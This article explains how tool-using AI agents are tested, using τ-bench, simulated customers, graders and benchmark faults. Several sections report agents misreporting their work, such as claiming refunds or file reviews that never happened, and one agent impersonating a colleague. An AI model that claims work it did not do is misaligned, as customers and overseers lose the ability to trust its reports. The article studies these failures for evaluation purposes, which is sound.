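# Testing AI agents that use tools: scenario tests, regression tests and comparative benchmarks

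## What is an agent evaluation, and how does it differ from checking a single answer?

An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it call tools over several steps towards a goal. Those calls can read from other systems or change them. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code, search the web and operate business software. In an agent evaluation, testers give the agent a task in a controlled environment, let it work until it stops, and check what it did. In older tests of language models, testers asked the model a question and compared its one reply with an expected answer. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) contrasts multiple-choice datasets, which measure accuracy on fixed labels, with agent benchmarks, where success means completing a task from end to end.

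A shop's refund agent might have three tools: one looks up an order, one returns the refund policy, and one issues a refund. The agent's language model only produces text, so it uses a tool by writing a *tool call*, a structured request to run a function, such as `issue_refund(order_id="4417", amount=48.00)`. The *scaffold*, the software around the model, runs the function and returns the result. It also supplies the list of tools and controls how much of the earlier conversation the model receives and when the agent stops. Testing an agent therefore means testing the model and scaffold together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. A change to either can change the test result.

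A separate program, the *evaluation harness*, sets up tasks, runs the agent on them, records the runs and grades them. (Some authors also call the scaffold a harness.) Each task is a *scenario*, with a starting state, a set of tools, often a simulated customer, and criteria for success.

### One trial, step by step

Suppose that in one scenario a customer wants a refund on order 4417, a kettle that cost $48 and arrived nine days ago, because the lid is cracked. The policy allows a refund within 30 days of delivery, for the amount paid, to the card used for the purchase. The agent succeeds if it issues exactly one refund of $48 on order 4417 and changes nothing else in the shop's records.

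The harness loads this state into a test copy of the shop's database, with an empty refunds table, and starts a *trial*, one attempt by the agent at the task. A second language model plays the customer, as in τ-bench, a public benchmark of customer-service tasks. The scaffold passes the customer's complaint to the agent's model. The model asks for the order number, receives it, and calls the lookup tool, which returns the price, the delivery date and the card. It then calls the policy tool, which returns the text with the 30-day rule. The third call, to the refund tool, is the first to change the shop's records. It writes a row to the refunds table and returns a confirmation number. The model tells the customer that $48 is on its way to the card, and the scaffold ends the run.

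The harness now holds two kinds of evidence. The *transcript* is the full record of the trial, with every message, tool call and tool result. The *outcome* is the state of the environment at the end, here the contents of the database. A *grader*, which may be code, a model or a person, decides whether the trial met a criterion. One grader might count the rows in the refunds table, and another might check the transcript to see whether the agent looked at the policy before issuing the refund. Anthropic outlines a similar refund task with graders for the customer's ticket, the amount, the identity check, and the tone and length of the conversation. A *suite* is a set of scenarios that the testers run and report together. This shop's suite would also include late requests, orders that do not exist and customers who ask for more than they paid.

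### When the message and the database disagree

In another version of this trial, the refund tool returns an error and the refunds table is empty, but the model still closes with the same sentence about $48 being on its way to the card. A person who read only that sentence would pass the trial, because it is the right thing to tell a customer with a valid claim.

Real agents fairly often claim to have completed an action in runs that fail. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, describes an airline agent that announced a $686 refund that was not in the database. Advani examined 9,876 published runs on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, by models from eight families. In 616 failed runs, the closing message claimed a completed action. That is about 6% of all runs and 36% of the failures. The share of failures was between 45% and 48% in the airline and retail tasks, but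 3% in the telecom tasks. The telecom share may be lower because the customer can also act on the system and check its state, but Advani does not claim to have shown this, since only one domain works that way. Advani labelled the closing messages by pattern matching, and human readers agreed with the labels on 91.5% of a sample of 200.

The problem also occurs outside customer service. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to review sets of files and compared their final reports with their tool calls. In 68% of runs the agent left at least one file unopened, and 80% of the reports on those runs either claimed a complete review or did not mention the unopened files.

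Conversely, an agent can reach the right final state but report it wrongly or fail to stop. The refund agent might record the $48 correctly and then tell the customer that the order does not qualify, or keep looking up the order until the scaffold cuts it off. The database is right, but the customer will probably write in again. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), a study of agents that move about and handle objects, counted such cases. One model reached the goal state in 399 episodes but never reported that it had finished in 201 of them, and in most of those it kept navigating.

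The database can also be correct when the agent has not followed the procedure. An agent that issues the $48 refund without opening the policy gets the right outcome by luck, and would also have paid a customer on day 40. Advani cites work by Cao and colleagues in which agents violated procedure in between 27% and 78% of the successes reported on τ-bench. So a test of the refund agent needs to check the outcome to establish whether the money moved, and the transcript to establish what the agent told the customer and how it reached that outcome.

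### What changes when the test is a whole run

Unlike a wrong answer to one exam question, an agent's mistake can affect the steps that follow, because each tool result enters the context from which the model produces its next step. If the refund agent misreads the delivery date, it can apply the policy correctly to the wrong date and refuse a valid claim. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The paper also examines a sample of 95 failed runs, most of them on question-answering tasks. On those tasks, the first fault came at a median of 18% of the way through the run, long before the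 failure showed. A language model annotated the runs, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

Actions also have effects outside the conversation. If a refund tool times out, the agent gets the same error message whether or not the refund went through. It may pay the customer twice if it tries again, or not at all if it gives up. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, built six simulated services that fail in such ways and graded 25,930 runs against a ledger of every effect that took place. When the agent could look up what had happened, the strongest models, instructed to act exactly once, repeated the action in 0.5% of runs. When the first request was still in transit, a lookup found nothing, and the same models repeated the action in 56% of runs. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as complete. A grader that compared only final balances would miss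 a duplicate that the agent later reversed. Li counts these too, because a customer who is refunded for a double charge has still been charged twice.

An agent can complete a task correctly in more than one way. The refund agent may read the policy before it looks up the order, or ask for a photograph of the lid first, and a test that requires one sequence will fail good runs. Correct runs can also end in different states, so Zhu and colleagues advise testers to accept every state that a successful agent could reach. They also advise checking the parts of the environment that the agent had no reason to change. Listing every acceptable result in advance is hard. For example, Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task on τ²-bench because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution.

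The same agent may also pass a scenario on one trial and fail it on the next, so a single trial is weak evidence. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) compare this in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* with the "flaky" tests of ordinary software, which can pass on one run and fail on another even though the program hasn't changed. With an agent, it is harder to tell whether a failure comes from a real defect, chance or a fault in the environment.

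An agent's score depends partly on those surroundings. A leftover refund from an earlier trial can make the next trial fail, and a policy document that contradicts the success criteria can make every trial fail. Tool design also affects the score. Li gave every action an optional idempotency key, a label that lets a service recognise a repeated request and execute it only once. The agents used the keys, and the rate of duplicates fell from 28% to 4% with the same models. The software that runs the agent can even produce the answer itself. When Wang and colleagues scanned a public collection of failed runs, they found that the model provider's content filter had stopped the agent in 26 of 58 runs by one system. In 25 of those, the experiment's script then printed a final answer that no agent had written, but human labellers had blamed one of the agents.

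### Compounding errors, and why the arithmetic misleads

Long runs invite a simple calculation. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, a task needs *N* steps, and any wrong step ruins the run. The chance of success is then *p* multiplied by itself *N* times:

P(success) = p^N

At 99% per step, the chance of completing 20 steps is 0.99^20 ≈ 0.818, or about 82%, and it drops below one half at 69 steps. If the success rate per step is *p*, an agent can take ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps before its overall success rate falls to *s*. Small gains per step therefore greatly increase the number of steps an agent can take. At 99.9% per step, the chance of success doesn't drop below one half until 693 steps.

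The formula assumes that accuracy is constant and independent from step to step and that the model never corrects itself, as Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) state in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. Neither assumption holds in general. Suppose the refund agent looks up the wrong order once in a hundred steps, but half the time notices that the customer's name does not match and looks again. Only 0.5% of steps then leave a lasting error, and 20 steps succeed with probability 0.995^20, about 90%. Wang and colleagues make the same point with a small model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or ruined beyond repair. Each step has a 3% chance of contaminating a clean run and a 5% chance of ruining a contaminated one. Without repair, about one run in ten has not been ruined after 100 steps. If the agent has a 25% chance at each step of repairing the contamination, the figure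 is about six in ten. They chose these numbers for illustration rather than measuring them.

*ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026) measured how often one small model, Qwen3-8B, repaired its own errors on two tool-use benchmarks, using a stronger model to mark the errors. About 84% of runs contained an error. The agent later repaired 19% of the faulty steps, and it repaired every error in only 14% of the runs that had any. At that rate of repair, the 82% above would rise to about 85%. Larger models may well do better, but a lot seems to depend on whether anything draws attention to the mistake. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a survival simulation, most agents eventually got past explicit error messages, one of them after 468 rejected attempts to place buildings. They did worse at preparing for later stages, where no error message prompted them. Similarly, the refund agent gets an error and tries again if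 it looks up an order number that does not exist, but if the number belongs to another customer, it gets a normal record and nothing prompts it to try again.

Agents often fail to correct an error even when the transcript contains evidence against it. In 72% of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues read, such evidence appeared before the run ended, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. These figures do not show how often agents repair their errors, because the sample excluded runs that an agent had rescued.

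One mistake can also make later mistakes more likely, in which case the formula overestimates the chance of success. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total of numbers from a list and inserted wrong totals into the history. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the models were at later steps. Models that reason at length before answering were largely unaffected.

Researchers have tried to answer this question by measuring how success falls as tasks get longer. Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), found that the data then available fitted a constant failure rate for each minute a task would take a human, and took this as a sign that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. Ord has since revised this, and *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* argues that agents succeed at long tasks more often than a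 constant rate predicts. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that researchers cannot answer the question from such curves. If some tasks are harder than others, agents fail the hard ones early, and the pooled failure rate falls even though it is constant within every task. Zhao then gave two models the same problems at two lengths. In all four experiments, the models were less accurate on the shared first steps when the full task was longer, and longer lists in the prompt seemed to account for much of the drop.

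The product *p*^*N* is therefore a baseline to compare measurements with, but a poor forecast. A shop that wants to know how often its agent completes a 20-step refund has to test the agent on the whole sequence.

### Checking one call and checking a finished task

Early tests of tool use did not run the tool calls. The best known, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, was already ranking models in March 2024 (Willison, 2024, *Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard*). Its first version gave a model a question and descriptions of some functions, then compared the model's call with an expected call. In the example in NVIDIA's *Function Calling Evaluation*, the expected answer to a question about the weather in San Francisco and New York is two calls to `get_weather`, one for each city. The checker parsed each call into a syntax tree, a structured form of the code, so that it could compare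 function names and arguments without running anything. This method was quick, needed few resources, and covered thousands of functions.

Applied to the refund agent, such a test would supply the order record and the policy, and expect `issue_refund` with order 4417 and $48. The two kinds of check catch different faults:

| Fault in the refund agent | Check of one call | Check of the finished task |
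|---|---|---|
| Wrong order number or amount in a call | Detects it and locates it | Detects it if it changed the outcome, without locating it |
| Agent announces a refund but never issues it | Misses it | Detects it |
| Agent pays twice after a timeout | Misses it | Detects it if the grader counts every refund |
| Agent misreads the order record and refuses a valid claim | Misses it if the test supplies the facts | Detects it |
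| Agent reads the policy first and the order second, which is harmless | May count it as an error | Accepts it |
| Agent never reads the policy but pays the right amount | Detects it only if the test expects that call | Misses it unless a grader reads the transcript |

Experiments with robots show that a model can write nearly every call correctly and still fail the task. In *RUIBench* (2026), which tests coding agents as robot controllers, Claude Code claimed success at the end of 82% of its failed episodes, and Codex did so in 71% of its own. Automatically retrying failed actions made false claims somewhat less common but did not raise the share of tasks that succeeded.

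According to Salesforce, which has worked with the Berkeley group on an audio version of the leaderboard, the second version added functions and prompts from outside contributors, and the third added tasks with several turns and steps. These tasks check the state that the calls leave behind. By the time of the group's 2025 paper, *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, leading models excelled at single calls but still struggled with memory and long tasks. Single-call checks are still useful as a first screen, because there is little point in testing a model with a simulated customer if it cannot fill in an order number. The documentation of Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, a version for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, recommends them for finding problems with tool calls before testing a model on more complex tasks.

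### Three uses for a suite

Testers build suites for three purposes, and each calls for different tasks. One is to find out what an agent can do. Anthropic calls these tests capability evals and recommends starting them with a low pass rate, because tasks the agent already handles leave nothing to improve. A task for the refund agent might involve an order with a gift card, a discount code and two of three items returned.

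A *regression test* checks whether the agent can still do what it could do before a change, such as a new model or a reworded instruction. The pass rate should be close to 100%, so that a drop stands out. Tasks first used to find where the agent needs to improve can later become regression tests. For example, once the agent handles the gift-card orders dependably, the team can use them to check that later changes haven't made it worse.

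A *comparative benchmark* is a shared suite for ranking different models or agents. It needs tasks that some agents pass and others fail. A good regression suite is nearly useless for this, because every serious candidate would score close to 100%. A benchmark also needs conditions that are fair to agents its makers did not build. The shop's own suite can assume the shop's three tools and refund policy, but a public ranking that did the same would mostly show which agent suited that shop.

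## How is a test scenario built from tools, data and simulated users?

To run the refund scenario, testers have to supply what the agent would find in a real shop: orders, tools that read and change them, a policy, and a customer. τ-bench, the benchmark of customer-service tasks, is a good example because its design is simple and later benchmarks have built on it.

### The parts of τ-bench

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates two businesses, a shop and an airline. The shop has 500 customers, 50 products, 1,000 orders and 115 tasks, and the airline has 300 flights, 2,000 reservations and 50 tasks. The agent can reach the database only through tools, and the simulated customer can reach it only by talking to the agent.

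Each tool is a short Python function that always makes the same change and returns the same result when given the same database and arguments. Seven of the shop's 15 tools change records. The code enforces some rules. The exchange tool, for example, returns an error if the order has not arrived yet. Other rules exist only in the written policy that the agent receives. For example, the airline's baggage allowance depends on the customer's membership tier and cabin, but the booking tool accepts any number of paid bags the agent enters. The agent sees no error message if it gets this wrong, so these rules test whether it applies the policy.

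A language model, originally GPT-4, plays the customer. It receives the messages so far and a private instruction with the customer's identity, wishes and preferences, but not the agent's tool calls. It ends the conversation by writing a stop marker, and the harness then grades the run.

In one of the shop's tasks, the model plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only one of these is possible, Davis wants the one that saves more money, and wants to know how much each would save. According to the instruction, Davis is also in debt, sad and very brief.

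The policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so Davis has to choose. The agent has to look up the order, find the cheapest pet bed and office chair in the catalogue, and work out both savings. The return saves $54.04 and the exchange saves $41.64. The only correct change to the database is therefore a return of the bottle, with the refund going to Davis's credit card. The harness grades the run with a reward that is either 0 or 1:

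r = r_action × r_output

The first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the one the correct return would produce. The second is 1 if the agent's messages to the customer contain the strings "54.04" and "41.64". An agent that returns the bottle but mentions only $54.04 scores 1 × 0 = 0. An agent that quotes both amounts and then makes the exchange also scores 0. The agent can look things up in any order and any number of times without affecting its score, because reading leaves the database unchanged.

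This reward can pass a run that broke procedure, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge, because an agent that returns the bottle without the confirmation the policy requires leaves the database in the same state as one that gets it. Any check of the final state alone has this weakness. The check on the messages is also crude, since an agent that rounds the saving to "about $54" fails.

### Leaving only one right outcome

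Comparing databases in this way is fair only if each task has one correct final state. If the instruction does not say which payment method the customer prefers, the simulated customer may pick a credit card in one trial and a gift card in the next. The final databases then differ, and the grader fails one of the runs even though the agent did nothing wrong. The kettle scenario would have the same problem if the shop also sent out spare parts and the instruction did not say whether the customer would settle for a new lid.

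Yao and colleagues built each business in three stages. They first designed the database structure, tools and policies by hand, keeping them as simple as they could so that the rules would stay consistent. GPT-4 then wrote code to generate the customers, products and orders, and they fixed minor bugs in the code. Finally, they drafted an instruction for each task, ran an agent on it, read the transcript and reworded anything ambiguous, repeating this until they were satisfied that only one outcome was possible. For the shop, they ran every task more than 40 times with a GPT-4 Turbo agent and checked the tasks it rarely or never passed.

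A success rate near zero can mean that a task is hard or that it is broken, and somebody has to read the transcripts to find out which. This checking still missed some faults. When Yao and colleagues examined 40 failed runs by GPT-4o in the shop, they traced four to typos or ambiguities in the instructions. Princeton HAL's public leaderboard, *τ-bench (airline, original)*, now lists known faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. Yao and colleagues also acknowledge some bias in the tasks, because they tuned the instructions with one agent.

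Testers can also run the agent without the policy to check whether the tasks need it. In the shop, GPT-4o's success rate fell only from 61% to 57%, so common sense was enough for most of the tasks it passed. At the airline, where the rules are more arbitrary, the rate fell from 33% to 11%. The shop therefore needs cases in which a sensible guess would be wrong, to test whether the refund agent applies the policy. One example is an order that the customer placed 35 days ago but received nine days ago, since the 30-day limit starts at delivery.

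### What later versions added

In τ-bench, only the agent can change the shared system. τ²-bench, released in June 2025, gives the simulated user tools as well. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*, a page of collected scores, describes the benchmark's telecom tasks as troubleshooting in which agent and user both use tools, so the agent has to get the user to take some of the steps. The refund agent would face the same difficulty if customers had to register a return in the shop's app before the refund tool would accept the order. The best agents now pass nearly all the telecom tasks, with Claude Opus 4.6 listed on the page at 99.3%.

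Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, the March 2026 release by the company behind the series, adds document search and voice, and corrects many of the older tasks.

The document-search part addresses an unrealistic feature of τ-bench, which gives the agent the whole policy at the start. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) creates a bank whose rules fill 698 documents, about 195,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). A task requires 18.6 of these documents and 9.5 tool calls on average. The documents also describe 51 tools that are not on the agent's initial list, which it can use only after finding the right page.

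Shi and colleagues began with a structured table of products and their properties, and had language models turn it into help articles and internal procedures. A program can use the table to check that a task has only one answer, for instance that only one savings account meets all of a customer's conditions. Two reviewers who had not written the tasks then worked through at least one solution to each task by hand. The task writers also scripted some of the simulated customer's behaviour. For example, if the agent freezes all three of the customer's debit cards, the customer reveals that one has turned up in a jacket pocket. The language model playing the customer improvises the rest of the customer's replies.

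In March 2026 the best agent, GPT-5.2 with a high reasoning setting, passed 25.5% of these tasks. Finding the documents was only part of the difficulty, because the best score was just 39.7% even when agents were given exactly the documents they needed. By May the best score without that help had risen to 37.4%. Qwen3.8 Max now leads the *τ³-Banking Benchmark* run by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, with 51.3%, and Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3 are less than a point behind. Part of the rise from 37.4% may come from differences in the firm's set-up.

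*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania et al., 2026) turns 278 tasks from τ²-bench into telephone calls. The harness converts the simulated customer's text into speech and can add an accent, background noise and a poor connection. The customer can also interrupt the agent. The harness advances the call in steps of 200 milliseconds and can pause the simulated clock while the model playing the customer produces its next move, so a slow but capable model can play someone who talks quickly. Because agents can say an amount in several ways, a language model checks what the agent told the customer, instead of a string check.

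A text agent using GPT-5 passed 85% of these tasks. Voice agents from Google, OpenAI and xAI passed between 31% and 51% with clean audio, and between 26% and 38% with noise, accents and interruptions. One misheard letter in a name or email address can stop the agent from finding the customer's account. These scores date from March 2026, and the voice models came out between December 2025 and February 2026, so current models may well do better.

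### Where the tools come from

The tools in τ-bench are imitations written in code. Testers can also run real software in isolation, connect the agent to live services, or have a language model make up the tool results. Each choice has a cost:

| Source of the tool results | Realism | Repeatability | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coded simulation | Covers only the behaviour its builders thought to write | High, because the same call on the same data gives the same result | High, because nothing outside the test changes |
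| Real software in a sandbox | High for the software, but the data and customers are usually invented | Good if testers restore the same version and data before each trial | High if the sandbox has no route to real customers or accounts |
| Live services | Highest | Low, because data and software change between trials | Low, because payments and messages are real |
| Imitation by a language model | Plausible, but results may contradict one another | Low, because the model may answer the same call differently | High, because no action takes place |

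Coded simulations suit tasks that change records, such as refunds, because a grader can inspect everything the agent changed. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) built 507 such tasks in a system called ThinkingBox, covering five kinds of business, including a shop, an insurer and a bank's internal IT desk. Before each trial, the harness restores the same starting records and opens a separate session, so that two trials never share a database. Writing these simulations takes a lot of work. The one for IT and HR support at a consulting firm alone covers 18 backend systems and 30 database tables.

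A simulation also leaves out whatever its builders forgot or found inconvenient. If the simulated refund tool never times out, the shop will not learn whether its agent pays twice after a timeout. Builders can add such faults on purpose, as *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* did in its simulated services.

Real software already provides many of these details. Code-repair benchmarks, for example, can run a project's tests on the agent's changes. For the refund agent, the testers could install a second copy of the shop's order system, fill it with invented customers and connect it to the payment provider's test mode. The agent would then see the system's actual error messages and odd field names. The copy takes longer to set up and reset than a few Python functions, and an update to the order system can unintentionally change the test. The testers also have to make sure the copy cannot email real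 customers.

Live services are most useful for tasks that only read data, such as looking up a delivery date on a courier's website. Li and colleagues mention MCP-Bench, a benchmark in which agents find and combine tools on live servers. Even in read-only tasks, a delivery date can change from one day to the next, and testers then have to update the expected answer. They can record the results and replay them later, but this works only while the agent makes the same calls as in the recording. With tools that write data, a mistake costs real money, and a second trial cannot start from the same state unless somebody undoes the changes made in the first.

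ToolEmu, which Ruan and colleagues released in 2023, uses a language model to imitate the tools. Given a description of the tool and the agent's call, the model writes a result that the tool might have returned. Testers can therefore try out tools that nobody has built yet or that would be too dangerous to run. Yao and colleagues say ToolEmu focuses on exposing safety risks when agents misuse tools, and note that the user provides all the information in a single opening instruction.

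Imitation seems better suited to this kind of search than to measuring how often an agent succeeds. Without a database to keep the results consistent, the model might price the kettle at $48 on one lookup and $52 on the next. A grader would also have no final records to compare with the right answer, so it would have to judge the run from the transcript.

### Do simulated customers behave like people?

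Yao and colleagues knew that their simulated customers had weaknesses. In one run, the customer approved a lamp that the agent recommended without checking its features. They argued that real customers also differ in skill and attention, and that the agent has to cope with all of them. In 2026, two studies tested how closely the simulated customers resembled real ones by having people take their place in τ-bench tasks with the same agent.

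For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited eight groups of about 40 people and one of 22. Six groups were American, divided by dialect (Standard American English or African American Vernacular English) and by three age bands. The other three were young adults in India, Kenya and Nigeria. Every participant played the customer in four of 18 shop tasks, and the agent was always GPT-4o.

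To choose the tasks, Seshadri and colleagues first ran the agent five times on every shop task with GPT-4o as the customer. They then took three tasks from each of six difficulty levels, from those the agent never passed to those it always passed. At each level *i*, they compared the success rate with people to the success rate with simulated customers, and averaged the gaps:

calibration error = Σ wᵢ |sᵢ(people) − sᵢ(simulated)|

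Here wᵢ is the share of human conversations at that level. The error is zero if the agent does equally well with people and simulated customers at every level.

The agent succeeded in 45.2% of conversations with Americans, compared with 50% with the simulated customer on the same tasks. The averages are close, but the calibration error was 15.1 percentage points. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks it had never passed in simulation, and with 39.0% on tasks it had passed 60% of the time. Some of this pattern would appear even with a perfect simulator, because with only five runs per task, the agent will have failed some tasks five times by bad luck and would do better on them in new runs with any customer.

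The differences between groups of people are harder to explain away. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English but 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap remained significant after Seshadri and colleagues adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second comes from the group of 22. The three countries outside the United States did not differ significantly. A shop that tested its agent with one simulated customer would get a single score, which would not show that the agent serves some customers much worse than others.

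In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play the customer in all 165 τ-bench tasks, with three people per task, and ran 31 language models in the same role. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with the one that was the easiest customer.

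The transcripts suggest why. People wrote short messages in 29% of their turns, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. They were polite in 15% of their turns, compared with 49% for GPT-4o. Simulated customers also tended to give their name, email address and order number together, while a person might only say they need help with a return. When things went wrong, people complained, while simulated customers more often suggested another way to proceed. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators create an "easy mode" for agents. A test of the refund agent with simulated customers may therefore never show whether it asks for a missing order number.

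Seshadri and colleagues found a similar difference in tone, and also a difference in who caused the failures. They read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. They attributed the failure to the customer in 62% of the conversations with people, compared with 40% of those with simulated customers. People misunderstood the task or carried out only part of it. A team that reads only simulated transcripts may therefore focus on the agent's mistakes and overlook the help that confused customers need.

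Zhou and colleagues built a realism index from 0 to 100 by combining four measures of behaviour with the match in success rates and the match in feedback. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. A simulator can do badly on style and still produce realistic success rates. GPT-4o scored only 31.5 out of 100 for communication style, but the calibration error in its success rates was 9.6 points, close to the 8.1 points between groups of people. GPT-5.1 was more lifelike in style and in its reactions to trouble, but its calibration error was 17.2 points. Testers who mainly want realistic success rates should check those rates directly, because natural-sounding messages are poor evidence for them.

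The post-task survey also showed a limit of τ-bench's reward. People judged 71% of the runs with a reward of 0 to be successful, and 33% of those with a reward of 1 to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some disagreement is expected, since a customer cannot see the database and may believe an agent that wrongly claims to have issued a refund. But a correct refusal also earns the same reward as a completed request, and the customer may rate the two differently.

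Better prompts have not solved the problem so far. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulated customer to use polite phrases sparingly, the calibration error fell for speakers of African American Vernacular English and for Indian and Kenyan participants, but rose for speakers of Standard American English and for Nigerians. Zhou and colleagues tested a prompt based on their findings with GPT-5 mini on 50 tasks. Some features moved closer to people's, but the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Task design can remove particular differences more reliably. In ThinkingBox, for example, the simulated customer has a list of facts to give only when the agent asks for them.

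In both studies, participants played customers by following instructions about someone else's order. A real customer who had lost $48 would probably try harder and complain more.

### Can a fixed simulator still compare agents fairly?

Many benchmark builders need a ranking more than an accurate success rate. One argument for giving every agent the same simulated customer is that they all get the same help, so the best agent still ranks first. In ThinkingBox, Li and colleagues test each model with the same cooperative customer. Zhou and colleagues say that simulators remain valuable for broad comparisons between models, despite the gaps they found.

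Scores obtained with different simulators should not appear in one ranking. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only the model playing the customer, the same GPT-4o agent's success rate on the full set of shop tasks ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. This nine-point difference is large enough to reorder many leaderboards.

Even when all agents are tested with the same simulator, the comparison can be unfair if the simulator's behavior helps some agents more than others. Suppose one refund agent asks for a missing order number and another guesses it. If the simulated customer always gives the number in the first message, both agents pass. The first would do better with real customers, who sometimes leave the number out. The two studies with people cannot show how often this happens, because each tested only one agent with people.

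In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) provide some evidence that broad rankings are stable. They ran 25 agents, built from 14 models, on the shop and airline tasks of τ²-bench, and had a language model judge the transcripts. The correlation between the judge's ranking and the ranking by the benchmark's reward was 0.94, where 1 would mean the same order. When a model from another company played the customer, the correlation was 0.93. But among pairs of agents whose rewards differed by less than 10 percentage points, the judge preferred the agent with the lower reward 31% of the time, compared with less than 1% for other pairs. All the conversations were simulated, so the results do not show that real customers would rank the agents in the same order.

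A fixed simulator can also be biased. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) told a simulated user to favour one agent by excusing its errors and giving it warmer feedback. This changed the agents' scores and ranks, but four published sets of checks on simulator quality, including the one from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, missed the bias. The experiment does not show that simulators favour an agent without being told to. It used tasks such as building web apps and designs, where the user's feedback steers the work. In the refund scenario, a friendly customer cannot change what the agent wrote to the refunds table, but can make the task easier by giving the order number sooner.

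The same paper offers some evidence that a simulator can rank agents well without being lifelike. The team tested six simulators on 351 real sessions, and the one that behaved most like the original users was not the one that best matched a reference ranking of agents. Teams therefore need to test the ranking itself. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* recommends comparing agents broadly with a simulator, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain, and reporting whether both methods rank the agents in the same order. For the shop, this might mean asking 20 or 30 people to request refunds from its two best candidates, especially if the simulated scores are only a few points apart.

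## How is an agent's run graded?

When the simulated customer ends the conversation, the graders judge the run from the transcript and the database. Anthropic advises testers to grade with code where they can, with a language model where they need more flexibility, and with people sparingly, to check the other two.

### Checks written in code

Grading with code is fast and cheap, and the same run always gets the same result. For an agent that changes records, the usual check compares the final database with the expected one, as τ-bench does. This check fails good runs when the testers have overlooked an acceptable result. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) found τ-bench tasks where the written criteria accepted an alternative solution but the database check failed the agent for making any change to the database.

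For coding agents, testers run program tests instead. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bug reports from Python projects, a fix passes if the tests that failed before now succeed and the other tests still do. Such tests can check for something the task never mentioned. Anthropic gives an example from an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. If a task asks for a script without saying where to save it, and the tests check only one location, an agent can fail through no fault of its own.

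Text matching, which looks for an expected answer in the agent's reply, is stricter still. One task in WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, is to name the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent that answered in a full sentence, naming Acadia National Park, failed because the grader accepted only those three words. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared the benchmarks' own rules with expert labels for 1,302 runs by web agents on five benchmarks. When the rules passed a run, the experts agreed 83.8% of the time, but the rules passed only 55.9% of the runs that the experts considered successful. The rules also ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o on WebArena, with success rates of 29.5% and 25.6%, while the experts put GPT-4o ahead, by 42.3% to 33.3%.

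Code can also check the tool calls in the transcript, for example whether the agent verified the customer's identity or refunded more than $100. This catches faults that don't show up in the database. These checks cannot show that the agent used what a tool returned, since an agent can open the refund policy and then ignore it.

### How much a faulty grader can change a score

Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% and later 95% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from the papers' code and data. Anthropic attributes the rise to grading fixes and a less constrained scaffold. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a post from the benchmark's team, reports that replacing the team's scaffold with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, raised the score to 78%, and that correcting the grading then raised it to 95%.

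The team had run each task three times by hand and accepted answers within a range calculated from those runs. When a program gave exactly the same number every time, the range didn't allow for rounding. In Anthropic's example, the grader rejected 96.12 because the reference answer was 96.124991…. Other tasks were so vague that the grader rejected answers based on a valid reading of the instructions. The team regraded eight of Opus 4.5's answers by hand and dropped a ninth task whose dataset had gone offline. When they built the benchmark, the best agents scored about 20%, so few agents did well enough to expose these faults.

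A faulty grader can also reward agents for ignoring instructions. Some tasks from METR, a research group that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, told the agent to reach a stated score, but the grader required a higher one. According to Anthropic, models such as Claude that followed the instructions therefore scored worse than models that ignored the stated goal. In a January 2026 revision of its 170 tasks, METR (2026) removed 15 and changed the definitions of 40, generally because a description was confusing, a task was easy to cheat on, or the scoring had errors.

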